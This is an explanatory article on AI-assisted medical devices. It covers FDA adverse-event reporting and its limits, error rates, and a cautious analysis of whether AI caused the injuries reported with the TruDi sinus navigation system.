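# Trust in AI-assisted medical devices: how surgical and diagnostic errors are reported, and how stakes shape appropriate reliance

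## What AI does inside a medical device, and how it can be wrong

An AI-assisted medical device is a regulated medical device in which software trained on data produces part of the output that a clinician uses. Developers train the software by adjusting it on many past examples, such as mammograms with known diagnoses, until it handles new ones acceptably well. Hospitals use these devices to mark suspected disease on scans, help surgeons navigate a patient's anatomy and detect abnormal heart rhythms. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether such a device may be sold and collects reports of injuries and malfunctions once it is in use.

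All these devices are sometimes wrong. Whether a clinician should trust one enough to act on its output without checking depends a good deal on how it goes wrong. A missed tumour may stay hidden for a year, while a surgeon may have only seconds to notice that the screen shows an instrument two millimetres from its actual position.

### What the software receives, and who acts on the result

Reading images is by far the most common job for AI in medical devices. The software receives a CT scan, a mammogram, a photograph of the retina or a digitised microscope slide, and it returns a mark on the suspicious spot, a score, or a yes or no. Usually a specialist then looks at the same image and decides. Paige Prostate Detect works this way. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that serves device makers, it was the first AI software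 the FDA authorised to help pathologists read prostate biopsy slides. IntuitionLabs dates the first AI-enabled device to 1995, when the FDA approved PAPNET, a system for rechecking Pap smears.

Triage software has the narrower task of checking incoming CT scans for serious conditions, such as a bleed in the brain, and moving the suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss delays the diagnosis but doesn't necessarily prevent it, though with a bleed the delay may matter a great deal. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which IntuitionLabs calls the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the picture first. If it misses the disease, the patient may go home undiagnosed.

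In surgery, the software receives a scan taken before the operation and continuous position signals from the instrument. It shows the tip of the instrument on an image of the patient's anatomy, sometimes with labels or a suggested route. The surgeon acts on that image, often immediately and with the instrument already inside the patient. The Berlin surgeon Oliver Kaschke, in *Navigation in skull base surgery* (2025), classes navigation as a passive technology because it only displays information and the surgeon makes every movement. A surgical robot's arms, by contrast, touch the patient and carry out the surgeon's movements.

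Unlike both of those jobs, monitoring is continuous. The software receives a constant signal, most often the heart's electrical trace, and sounds an alarm or flags a stretch of the recording. A nurse at the bedside may have to respond immediately, while a cardiologist reviewing a week of recordings from a wearable monitor has longer. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, lists detecting potential arrhythmias (irregular heart rhythms) among device companies' main current uses of AI.

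Some devices fit none of these descriptions. MedTech Dive also mentions AI that speeds up imaging. Its output is the scan itself, so any error is already in the image when a radiologist or another program looks at it.

### How surgical navigation works

Surgical navigation combines several technologies, and AI need not be one of them. Kaschke traces it to the early 1990s and reports that almost every ear, nose and throat clinic in richer countries now has access to a system. Surgeons use navigation for biopsies, removing tumours, implants and placing electrodes, according to an FDA notice reposted by MedWrench, a medical equipment website. It is especially useful in the sinuses, where only thin bone separates the instrument from the eye and the brain.

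One example is the TruDi Navigation System V3, which Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, developed for operations on the sinuses and the base of the skull. The summary sent to the FDA in June 2023, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics publishes, lists the system's parts and what each one does.

Before the operation, the patient has a CT or MR scan, which the system loads as a three-dimensional model. Kaschke says the scan needs a resolution of about half a millimetre per slice. The surgeon navigates by this model throughout the operation, and so sees the patient's head as it was on the day of the scan.

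Next the surgeon lines up the model with the patient's head, a step called registration. With TruDi, the surgeon uses a probe to match the patient's face to the CT image, and the software calculates the shift and rotation that make the two fit best. A small error in the fit at the face can become larger deeper in the head. If the rotation is wrong by just one degree, a point 80 millimetres deeper is off by about 1.4 millimetres. Kaschke considers markers anchored in bone the most reliable method at present, though combinations of masks and surface matching are accurate enough for work at the skull base. Researchers are still trying to improve accuracy in the deep structures.

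A 2019 recall seems to have stemmed from a problem with registration. (A recall can involve correcting a device rather than removing it from the market.) Medtronic warned hospitals that some of its devices, used together, could cause surgeons to misplace electrodes in the brain during deep brain stimulation surgery. According to the FDA record, the company told customers to consider which registration method was appropriate and to test the registration's accuracy on several known anatomical landmarks before navigating by it.

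Once the map fits the patient, the system has to track the instrument. Optical systems use infrared cameras to detect small lights or reflective spheres on the patient and the instruments. TruDi uses a pad that generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The system calculates the tip's position from that current ten times a second. A second sensor on the patient's forehead lets it compensate when the head moves. Kaschke rates the two methods as about equally accurate in practice.

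The last step is the display, which shows the tip as an icon on top of the scan. The display can fail even when every earlier step has worked. In November 2021, Medtronic Navigation sent correction notices about its brain biopsy software. The on-screen depth gauge could get out of sync with the rest of the display and show the needle in the wrong position. The FDA attributed the problem to software design.

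Innolitics gives two accuracy figures for TruDi V3. The tracking alone had an error of 0.55 millimetres when engineers compared it with the positions of a highly accurate robot. The complete workflow, including registration, had an error of 1.2 millimetres in a simulation. Both are within the specification of 2 millimetres, but that is a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, so single readings can be worse. Neither test involved a patient. In a real operation, the surgeon also cuts and removes tissue, but the map stays the same. Kaschke lists reliable modelling of such changes among the things navigation still needs.

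The FDA warned about accuracy errors in navigation systems in June 2017. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017), the agency advised assessing accuracy repeatedly throughout a procedure. It had not found any particular system to be riskier than the others, and it still believed that the benefits outweighed the risks for suitable patients and properly trained surgeons. Decent evidence supports that belief in sinus surgery. Kaschke cites pooled studies in which the odds of a serious complication with navigation were 0.36 times the odds without it. But the underlying data are mixed, and firm proof that navigation by itself reduces complications would require a prospective study of about 35,000 patients.

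Nothing described so far requires machine learning. Magnetic tracking relies on physics and geometry, and manufacturers sold navigation systems long before the AI boom. Machine learning may enter when software interprets the scan, for instance by outlining the sinuses or labelling the optic nerve (segmentation), or by proposing a path to the target. Kaschke describes planning software that lets a surgeon mark structures, access corridors and danger zones, then see them overlaid on the endoscope's picture during the operation. Either a person or a trained program can draw these markings. TruDi V3 added manual editing of the segmentation and a three-dimensional view of the path to the target. Innolitics' published summary does not mention machine learning in connection with either feature, so a feature's name is not enough to tell whether it uses AI.

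A tracking error shows the surgeon the instrument's tip in the wrong place on a correct map, while a labelling error makes the map itself wrong even if the tip is placed correctly. Because either error can result in the instrument going somewhere the surgeon did not intend, it is hard to tell whether AI contributed to the injuries reported in sinus surgery, though this is only one of the reasons.

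### False alarms and misses

Errors are easier to count when a device gives a yes-or-no answer. A false positive occurs when the device flags a person who does not have the disease, and a false negative occurs when it misses a person who does. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 60 of them have the disease. The device has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 54 of the 60 and misses 6. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy people, or 497.

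| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| No alarm | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

So only 54 of the 551 alarms are right, or about one in ten. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is the number that matters to the person looking at an alarm. A specificity of 95% means that 95% of healthy people get no alarm, not that 95% of alarms are correct. Because healthy people far outnumber sick ones here, even a 5% error rate among them produces many more false alarms than true ones.

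The right response to the same device can therefore differ from place to place. In a specialist clinic where 3,000 of every 10,000 patients have the disease, the device, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would raise 2,700 correct alarms and 350 false ones, so almost nine in ten alarms would be right. But the absence of an alarm would be less reassuring, because about one in 23 such results would be a miss, compared with about one in 1,600 in the screening group.

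Developers can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Most such software calculates a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the cutoff would catch some of the 6 missed cases but cause more than 497 false alarms. The better cutoff depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless follow-up, which the software cannot determine.

False alarms accumulate in continuous monitoring because the device repeats the same test many times. For example, a heart monitor that assesses each minute of the signal separately, with a specificity of 99.9%, would run 1,440 tests a day. A patient with a normal rhythm would set off one or two false alarms a day, and a ward of 20 such patients would set off nearly 30.

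These terms don't fit navigation very well. A navigation error is a distance, and how much it matters depends on what is nearby. An error of two millimetres may be harmless in the middle of a large sinus and disastrous next to the optic nerve.

### How a device reaches the market

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. According to the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. Roughly, the new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. For TruDi V3, the predicate was TruDi V2, and the evidence came from bench tests and a simulation. The FDA cleared it on July 21,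 2023, four weeks after receiving the submission. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate can use a third route, De Novo.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its update of September 4, 2026, which covered decisions up to June 29, according to IntuitionLabs. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reports that 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 entries and cardiovascular medicine for 154. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, but trials of what the devices do for patients have not kept up (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

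According to Mesko, none of the authorised devices used generative AI as of September 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices, which the agency thinks may pose risks that other AI devices do not.

The total of 1,614 is also a rough count. The FDA says on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive. The agency identifies devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, so a device whose summary omits those terms may not appear. Each entry counts equally, whether it is a scanner add-on consisting entirely of a trained model or a navigation system that uses machine learning only to label the anatomy.

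## How device errors are reported, and what a report can prove

After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns about its errors mainly through adverse event reports. Each one is a notice that a device may have played a part in a death, an injury or a malfunction. The agency publishes the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). More than 95% come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. So most of what the public can learn about a device's failures comes from the company that sells it, which often had no representative present when the failure happened.

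### What US law requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets out three kinds of reportable event. A death or serious injury is reportable if the device may have caused or contributed to it. A malfunction that hurt nobody is reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. If a surgeon nicks the tissue around the eye and has to operate again to save the patient's sight, the injury counts as serious even though the patient can still see.

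"May have" sets a deliberately low bar for reporting. The phrase "caused or contributed" covers bad design, poor labelling and user error as well as outright failure, so a surgeon's mistake doesn't excuse a hospital from filing a report. Filing is not an admission of fault, and a company can deny in the report itself that its device had anything to do with the injury.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
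|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, reportable malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need urgent remedial action, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths, serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Reportable malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
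| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and injury reports. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page, they do not have to report malfunctions, but they can do so voluntarily through the MedWatch programme, which is also open to individual clinicians and patients. A doctor's private office does not count as a facility and does not have to report anything.

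### Adverse events, malfunctions, use errors and recalls

An adverse event, in the narrow sense, is harm to a patient that a device may have contributed to. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended, whether or not anyone is hurt. A use error is something a person does or fails to do, such as skipping the accuracy check after registration. A recall is a company's action to address a problem with a device.

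A malfunction, a use error, an adverse event and a recall can each occur without the others. If a navigation display freezes and the surgeon notices and stops, that is a malfunction with no adverse event. If the surgeon misreads a correct display and injures the patient, there is an adverse event and a use error but no malfunction. A company can also recall a device before it has hurt anyone. MAUDE distinguishes these to some extent, with separate fields for adverse events, product problems and recall numbers.

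It is harder to define a malfunction when software gives probabilistic answers. The regulation counts claims on the label among a device's specifications, so if the label of the screening device in the earlier example states its sensitivity of 90%, occasional misses are consistent with those specifications. One missed tumour is therefore not clearly a malfunction, although it may well be reportable as an injury if the delay harmed the patient. Missing forty of every hundred tumours would fall well short of the label's claim, but someone would have to count the misses to find that out. Navigation has a similar problem, since one reading that is off by 2.5 millimetres does not by itself breach TruDi's average of 2 millimetres.

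### From the operating room to the database

Suppose a navigation screen shows the tip of an instrument three millimetres from where it really is, and the surgeon breaks through the thin bone between the sinuses and the brain. Fluid leaks out, but the surgeon repairs the hole and the patient recovers. This still counts as a serious injury because the patient needed surgery to prevent lasting damage.

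A device error may go unreported because no one recognizes it. A leak can also happen in a difficult operation when no device is at fault, so the surgeon first has to suspect the device. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, list the usual reasons events go unreported: staff do not connect the event with a device, do not know how to report it, or work in a place where people generally don't report such events.

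If the surgeon does suspect the navigation system, someone at the hospital decides whether to report the case. The hospital need not report it if a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device played no part. The hospital then keeps the reasoning on file, normally for two years. It can reach this conclusion before anyone outside the hospital has examined the software.

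If the surgeon had noticed the error in time, the hospital would not have had to report it to anyone. Leaving it unreported would lose useful evidence, because a near miss can show a navigation fault more clearly than an injury can. The surgeon has seen that the display was wrong, and there is no complication to make the cause harder to establish.

In this case the hospital has ten working days to inform the manufacturer. It doesn't have to send the FDA an individual report, since the patient survived. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, so even if both meet their deadlines, the FDA may first see the details about six weeks after the operation.

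The manufacturer may or may not examine the device during that time. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in 37% of the 5.1 million MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2019. For a navigation error, the useful evidence would be the patient's scan, the registration data and a log of what the screen showed, and a hospital that returns only the instrument provides very little of this.

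The manufacturer also chooses codes that describe the problem. In reports the FDA received between May and September 2026, companies chose "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" 67,215 times and "Computer Software Problem" 9,388 times, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. None of the forty most frequent codes mentions AI. A navigation error might go under software, display, incorrect readings or no identified problem, depending on who fills in the form.

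One event can also produce several reports. If the patient had died, the hospital and the manufacturer would both have had to report the death to the FDA, and the surgeon and the patient's family could each have filed a voluntary report. A company that hears about the same event from several people may combine their accounts into one report, but reports filed by others remain separate. If a report names two devices, such as the navigation system and the instrument attached to it, MAUDE lists each device separately in its search results.

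Before publishing a report, the FDA replaces trade secrets with "(b)(4)" and private medical information with "(b)(6)", according to its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The agency also withholds the hospital's name in nearly all cases. There are good reasons for this, but an outsider reading five similar reports may be unable to tell whether they come from five hospitals or one.

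When a manufacturer sends a follow-up, the FDA adds the new text to the published entry and shows the date of the latest submission. MAUDE covers only the past ten years and returns at most 500 records per search (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026, *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*).

### Late and missing reports

The best evidence on delay comes from a study published in The BMJ in March 2025. US researchers examined the 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that reached the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date the company said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

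| Time from company's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) were demonstrably late. Two thirds of these late reports were more than five months overdue, and 1,004 were reports of deaths. Among reports on high-risk devices, 22.4% were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. The BMJ Group's announcement opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, but that seems to include reports with missing or invalid dates.

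Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of late reporting, which suggests that a regulator could fix much of the problem by focusing on a few companies. The researchers recommended more active enforcement, according to MedTech Dive. They could not determine why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed patients. The true delays may be longer, because the companies supplied the starting dates themselves.

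That study could measure only reports that eventually arrived. Evidence about unreported events comes from surveys of clinicians. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled such surveys and found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. This suggests that well under half of those who had encountered an event had ever reported one. The share of events reported could be lower still, because someone who has seen ten and reported one counts as a reporter. But results varied enormously between surveys, so neither percentage should be assumed to apply to a particular hospital. At one Saudi hospital, *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that over 66% of intensive-care nurses had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only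 2% could name the national reporting system.

Some events are hidden in summary reports, in which a company tells the FDA about several events at once. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a second BMJ study, from November 2026, of these reports. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a programme that let companies file quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, but it kept allowing summaries through exemptions that it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the company identified no device or use problem. In 11%, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, and those mistakes alone removed nearly 12,000 events from the count.

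### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Three quantities determine how many reports a device receives:

reports = uses × events per use × share of events reported

Only the middle one, events per use, describes how dangerous the device is. Take two imaginary navigation systems.

| | Uses | Events per use | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
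| System B | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 25% | 5 |

System A has four times as many reports as System B, yet an operation with System B is ten times as likely to go wrong. Someone who saw only the report counts in the last column would choose the wrong system. MAUDE supplies only those counts. It does not record how often hospitals use a device, and nobody knows what share of events is reported. If a system has 20 reports, and the share reported could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, there may have been between 40 and 400 events. Even this range assumes one report per event, but some events are reported more than once, and a summary report can cover many events.

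Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. Saudi Arabia's regulator received 26 device reports in 2011, 410 in 2012 and 68 in 2013, probably because people reported more and then stopped, not because devices became more dangerous for a year. Publicity can also increase reports about a single product. So can rising sales, which is one difficulty with the reports on sinus navigation. The FDA says that nobody should use these reports to calculate rates, track changes in rates or compare devices.

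The share of errors that get reported may be especially low for AI devices. If software mislabels a structure on a scan or fails to mark a tumour, the screen looks normal. Kale and colleagues expected particularly few reports of indirect harm, where the device misleads a clinician whose decision then hurts the patient. Having few reports about an AI device is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

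A single report usually proves only that somebody told the manufacturer or the FDA about an event and thought the device might be involved. That is enough to start an investigation, and a cluster of similar reports is a better reason to start one. To show that AI caused an injury, an investigator would need to know which software version was running, what it displayed, what was actually true at that moment, and whether the clinician acted on the display. The MAUDE entry has fields for the lot number, the expiry date and whether someone had reprocessed a single-use device, but none for the software version or whether an AI feature was switched on. A reporter can include these details in the free-text description, but the form doesn't prompt for them.

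### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a "serious incident." An incident can be a malfunction, a decline in performance, a use error due to the device's ergonomics, or inadequate information from the manufacturer. It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health, or a serious threat to public health. The word "indirectly" matters for diagnostic software, which can harm a patient only through somebody's decision.

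Manufacturers also have less time to report than in the United States. Article 87 of the regulation gives them 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 for a serious public health threat. A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway. Great Britain has had the same deadlines since June 16, 2025, when its new rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

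Article 73 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, but it will add little to the reporting of injuries. Where the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, the duty covers only incidents that breach EU laws protecting fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. Injury reporting remains under the Medical Device Regulation. An amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covered, including medical devices.

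Shorter deadlines don't help outsiders much if they cannot read the reports. In 2024, Kale and colleagues found public sources only in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. The British source contained field safety notices, in which manufacturers describe corrective actions, rather than event reports. The Australian database had no search term for AI, so the researchers planned to search for "software" and sort the results by hand. None of the three countries had a reporting process specifically for AI.

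### A new database and new channels

The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it launched in March 2026. AEMS is to hold reports on all the products the FDA regulates and publish them in real time. Device reports were due to move there by the end of May. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* page later gave July 27 as the date and still lists the change as upcoming. On August 18, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. Real-time publication would let the public see reports sooner after the FDA receives them, but it would not stop companies from sending reports six months late or surgeons from failing to write them.

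Other efforts try to get more information from hospitals. Since 2002, the FDA has run MedSun, a network of over 300 clinical facilities that submit reports through a secure website (FDA, 2026). In August 2026, ECRI, a US nonprofit, expanded its network for reporting device problems to include AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Healthcare providers can use it to report AI-related risks. Such a channel could pick up the malfunctions and near misses that hospitals are not required to report to anyone.

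In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that reports had begun to arrive and that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build it and wants to measure how devices perform over time. By following every use of a device and checking the results, a hospital could learn how often the device was used and find errors that nobody noticed at the time, which collecting more reports cannot do. An editorial published with the 2025 BMJ study argued for the same approach to medical devices in general, using data from routine care. Schabacker did not give a timetable for the FDA work or name any participating hospitals.

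## Did AI cause the injuries reported in sinus surgery?

The best-known reports about an AI device concern TruDi, the sinus navigation system to which Acclarent added machine learning in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared the reports from before and after the change. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

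In most of the injury reports, TruDi allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, from the nose. In another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull by mistake. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Nobody has confirmed these reports, and Reuters said AI's role is unclear. Some people who repeated the story were less careful. Within a week, Paone (2026) wrote on a trade website, in *Reuters publishes alarming report about AI in the OR*, that the investigation was about errors "caused by faulty AI performance."

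To get from the rise in reports to that conclusion, four things have to be true:

1. Reports rose after Acclarent added AI.
2. The rise reflects more errors per operation, and not only more operations or more reporting.
3. The AI caused those errors.
4. The errors caused the injuries.

The rise in reports is real. The evidence for the rest is much thinner.

### The two lawsuits

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a blocked sinus. Her surgery was on June 23, 2022, according to the court docket cited in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Her suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that the injury to a carotid artery led to a clot and then a stroke. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon on May 19, 2023, according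 to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026). Her suit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke the same day.

Fernihough's suit makes the more detailed claims about AI. It alleges that Acclarent's president at the time wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that Acclarent went ahead with a goal of "only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology." Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave any such warning. A protective order covers the material filed to support these claims, so reporters could not read it. The former president did not respond to Reuters.

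Even if the allegation about the goal is true, it is unclear what 80% means. It probably doesn't refer to tracking, because engineers measure tracking errors in millimetres. If it means that the software could label one structure in five wrongly, that is alarming. But developers often grade outlining software by how much its outline overlaps an expert's, and an 80% overlap can reflect a small error. For example, if the software drew a nerve 4 millimetres wide at the right size but slightly to one side, an 80% overlap would put the label about 0.6 millimetres off. That is roughly half the error that engineers measured for TruDi's whole workflow in a simulation. Without the court documents, nobody outside the case can tell which reading is right or whether Acclarent met the goal.

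Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The FDA's January 2020 clearance file fits that account, listing Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra is right that a report does not establish a cause, but most of the injury reports also describe a specific fault in what TruDi showed.

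Dean's account of what was on the screen will probably matter in both cases. Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi, according to federal payment records that Reuters examined. Dean's attorney said patient privacy and the litigation prevented any comment.

One appeals court has ruled in the dispute, but only on a procedural question, not on what caused the stroke. Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court for permission to question Acclarent under oath and see its documents to find out whether she had a case, and the trial judge agreed. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) reversed that order in June 2024 because Ralph had not shown why she needed the company's testimony before filing a suit.

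Ralph then sued in Dallas County. In January 2025 her lawyers asked the court to order Dean, who is not a party to her suit, to hand over evidence. Both suits were still in progress when Reuters published its report, and the AI Incident Database's entry on Fernihough's case, created in June 2026, mentions no ruling.

### Did errors become more frequent?

Reports about TruDi went from roughly one every five months before the AI features to two a month after, so a longer period of observation does not explain the rise. Surgeons first used TruDi on April 16, 2018, according to Hearing Review, a trade magazine, and Acclarent announced the AI features on September 30, 2021. The period before the announcement lasted about 41 months, and the period from then until November 2025 lasted about 50.

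Chance is not a good explanation for the gap either. Even a device that averaged 16 reports over such a period would produce eight or fewer only about one time in 45, if the reports were independent.

But more operations or fuller reporting could produce the same rise (see the earlier formula). Neither Acclarent nor Integra has published how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in either period, so the volumes in this table are invented.

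| | Operations before | Reports per 1,000 | Operations after | Reports per 1,000 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 2,000 | 4 | 50,000 | 2 | Halved |
| Slow growth | 20,000 | 0.4 | 50,000 | 2 | Five times higher |

Both rows have eight reports before the change and 100 after it. TruDi became safer in the first row, or at least produced fewer reports per operation, but became much worse in the second.

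Growth and reporting habits could explain the whole rise if their combined effect were a factor of 12.5. For example, there could have been five times as many operations, with each problem two and a half times as likely to be reported. This is plausible for a new product. TruDi was first used in 2018, at two facilities, and the period before the AI launch included the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals postponed many elective operations.

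TruDi also changed in other ways. The January 2020 clearance extended its approved use from the nose and sinuses to ear, nose and throat surgery at the base of the skull, where a small error can do more damage. The FDA (2020) cleared a new tracked probe for the system that March, and version 3 added support for more instruments in 2023. Each new instrument adds a chance of bad calibration or incompatibility. If surgeons adopted the new uses and instruments gradually, most of the effect of these changes would have come after September 2021 and would look like an effect of the AI.

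Reporting may also have changed. Integra took over in 2024, and a new owner may handle complaints differently. A lawsuit can prompt people to report older events.

The dates of the reports would help to separate these explanations, but Reuters gives only the totals for the two periods. A jump in the months after hospitals installed the AI software would point towards the update, while a jump in 2024 would fit the change of owner or the publicity better.

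### Could the AI put an instrument in the wrong place?

AI has a limited role in TruDi. Acclarent (2021) described two AI features at launch. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan taken before surgery, and TruDi can then alert the surgeon when an instrument comes near one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone. TruDi tracks instruments with a magnetic field, as it did before 2021, and Acclarent did not describe this tracking as AI.

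This fits poorly with the theory that AI caused the injuries, because a labelling error by TruSeg would not normally move the icon that shows the tip.

The AI could still have contributed. If TruSeg drew the carotid artery a few millimetres from its real position, or missed it, the surgeon might get no alert, think the instrument was safely away from the artery, and afterwards report that TruDi had shown the wrong location. (Acclarent's announcement does not mention the carotid among the structures TruSeg labels.) A surgeon who expects an alert may also check the instrument's position less often. No public evidence shows that either happened.

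It is also possible that the update that added the AI broke something else. Adding a labelling feature may require changes to code that the display or the tracking uses, and those changes could introduce an ordinary bug. One of the lawsuits alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the software changes made to incorporate AI, which could refer to such a bug or to a mistake by the trained model. The difference matters for preventing more injuries, because retraining the model would not fix a bug in the display.

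Navigation systems were showing instruments in the wrong place well before TruDi had any AI. FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) linked such errors to deaths and serious injuries, and sorted the causes into six groups:

- **Software and hardware:** software anomalies, and damaged or defective parts.
- **System complexity:** mistakes by users in setting up or operating the system.
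- **Compatibility:** instruments that do not work properly with the system.
- **Anatomical complexity:** tissue that shifts or changes shape during surgery.
- **Registration and tracking:** a poor match between scan and patient, or a marker that moves.
- **Image quality:** scans that are incomplete or lack detail.

Several of these apply to a magnetic system like TruDi. Metal objects near the patient can distort the field. If the sensor on the patient's forehead slips, the system cannot immediately detect it, and the displayed positions will be wrong until somebody notices. A report that TruDi showed the wrong location could therefore fit any of the six groups. The AI could still be the cause, since a labelling mistake would count as a software anomaly, but a wrong location on the screen is little reason on its own to suspect machine learning.

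### What the recalls show

Three recalls of TruDi products since the AI launch provide better evidence than the reports, because the company acknowledged a particular fault in each case. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records the first, and the website RegDataLab republishes the FDA's descriptions of the other two (RegDataLab, 2024, 2025). All three are Class II, the middle of the FDA's three grades of seriousness.

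| Recall began | Product | Fault | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21, 2023 | Navigation system with software version 2.3.1, when used with the TruDi curette | The screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place | 141 |
| July 9, 2024 | Straight suction instruments from six lots | Wrong calibration could make the tip's displayed position differ from its real one | 265 |
| October 3, 2025 | Adapter for connecting instruments, when used with certain versions of the patient tracker | The combination might not meet the accuracy specification | 1,198 |

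None of these records mentions machine learning, TruSeg or TruPath. The faults fall into the categories in the FDA's 2017 list, and two of the three are in instruments or accessories.

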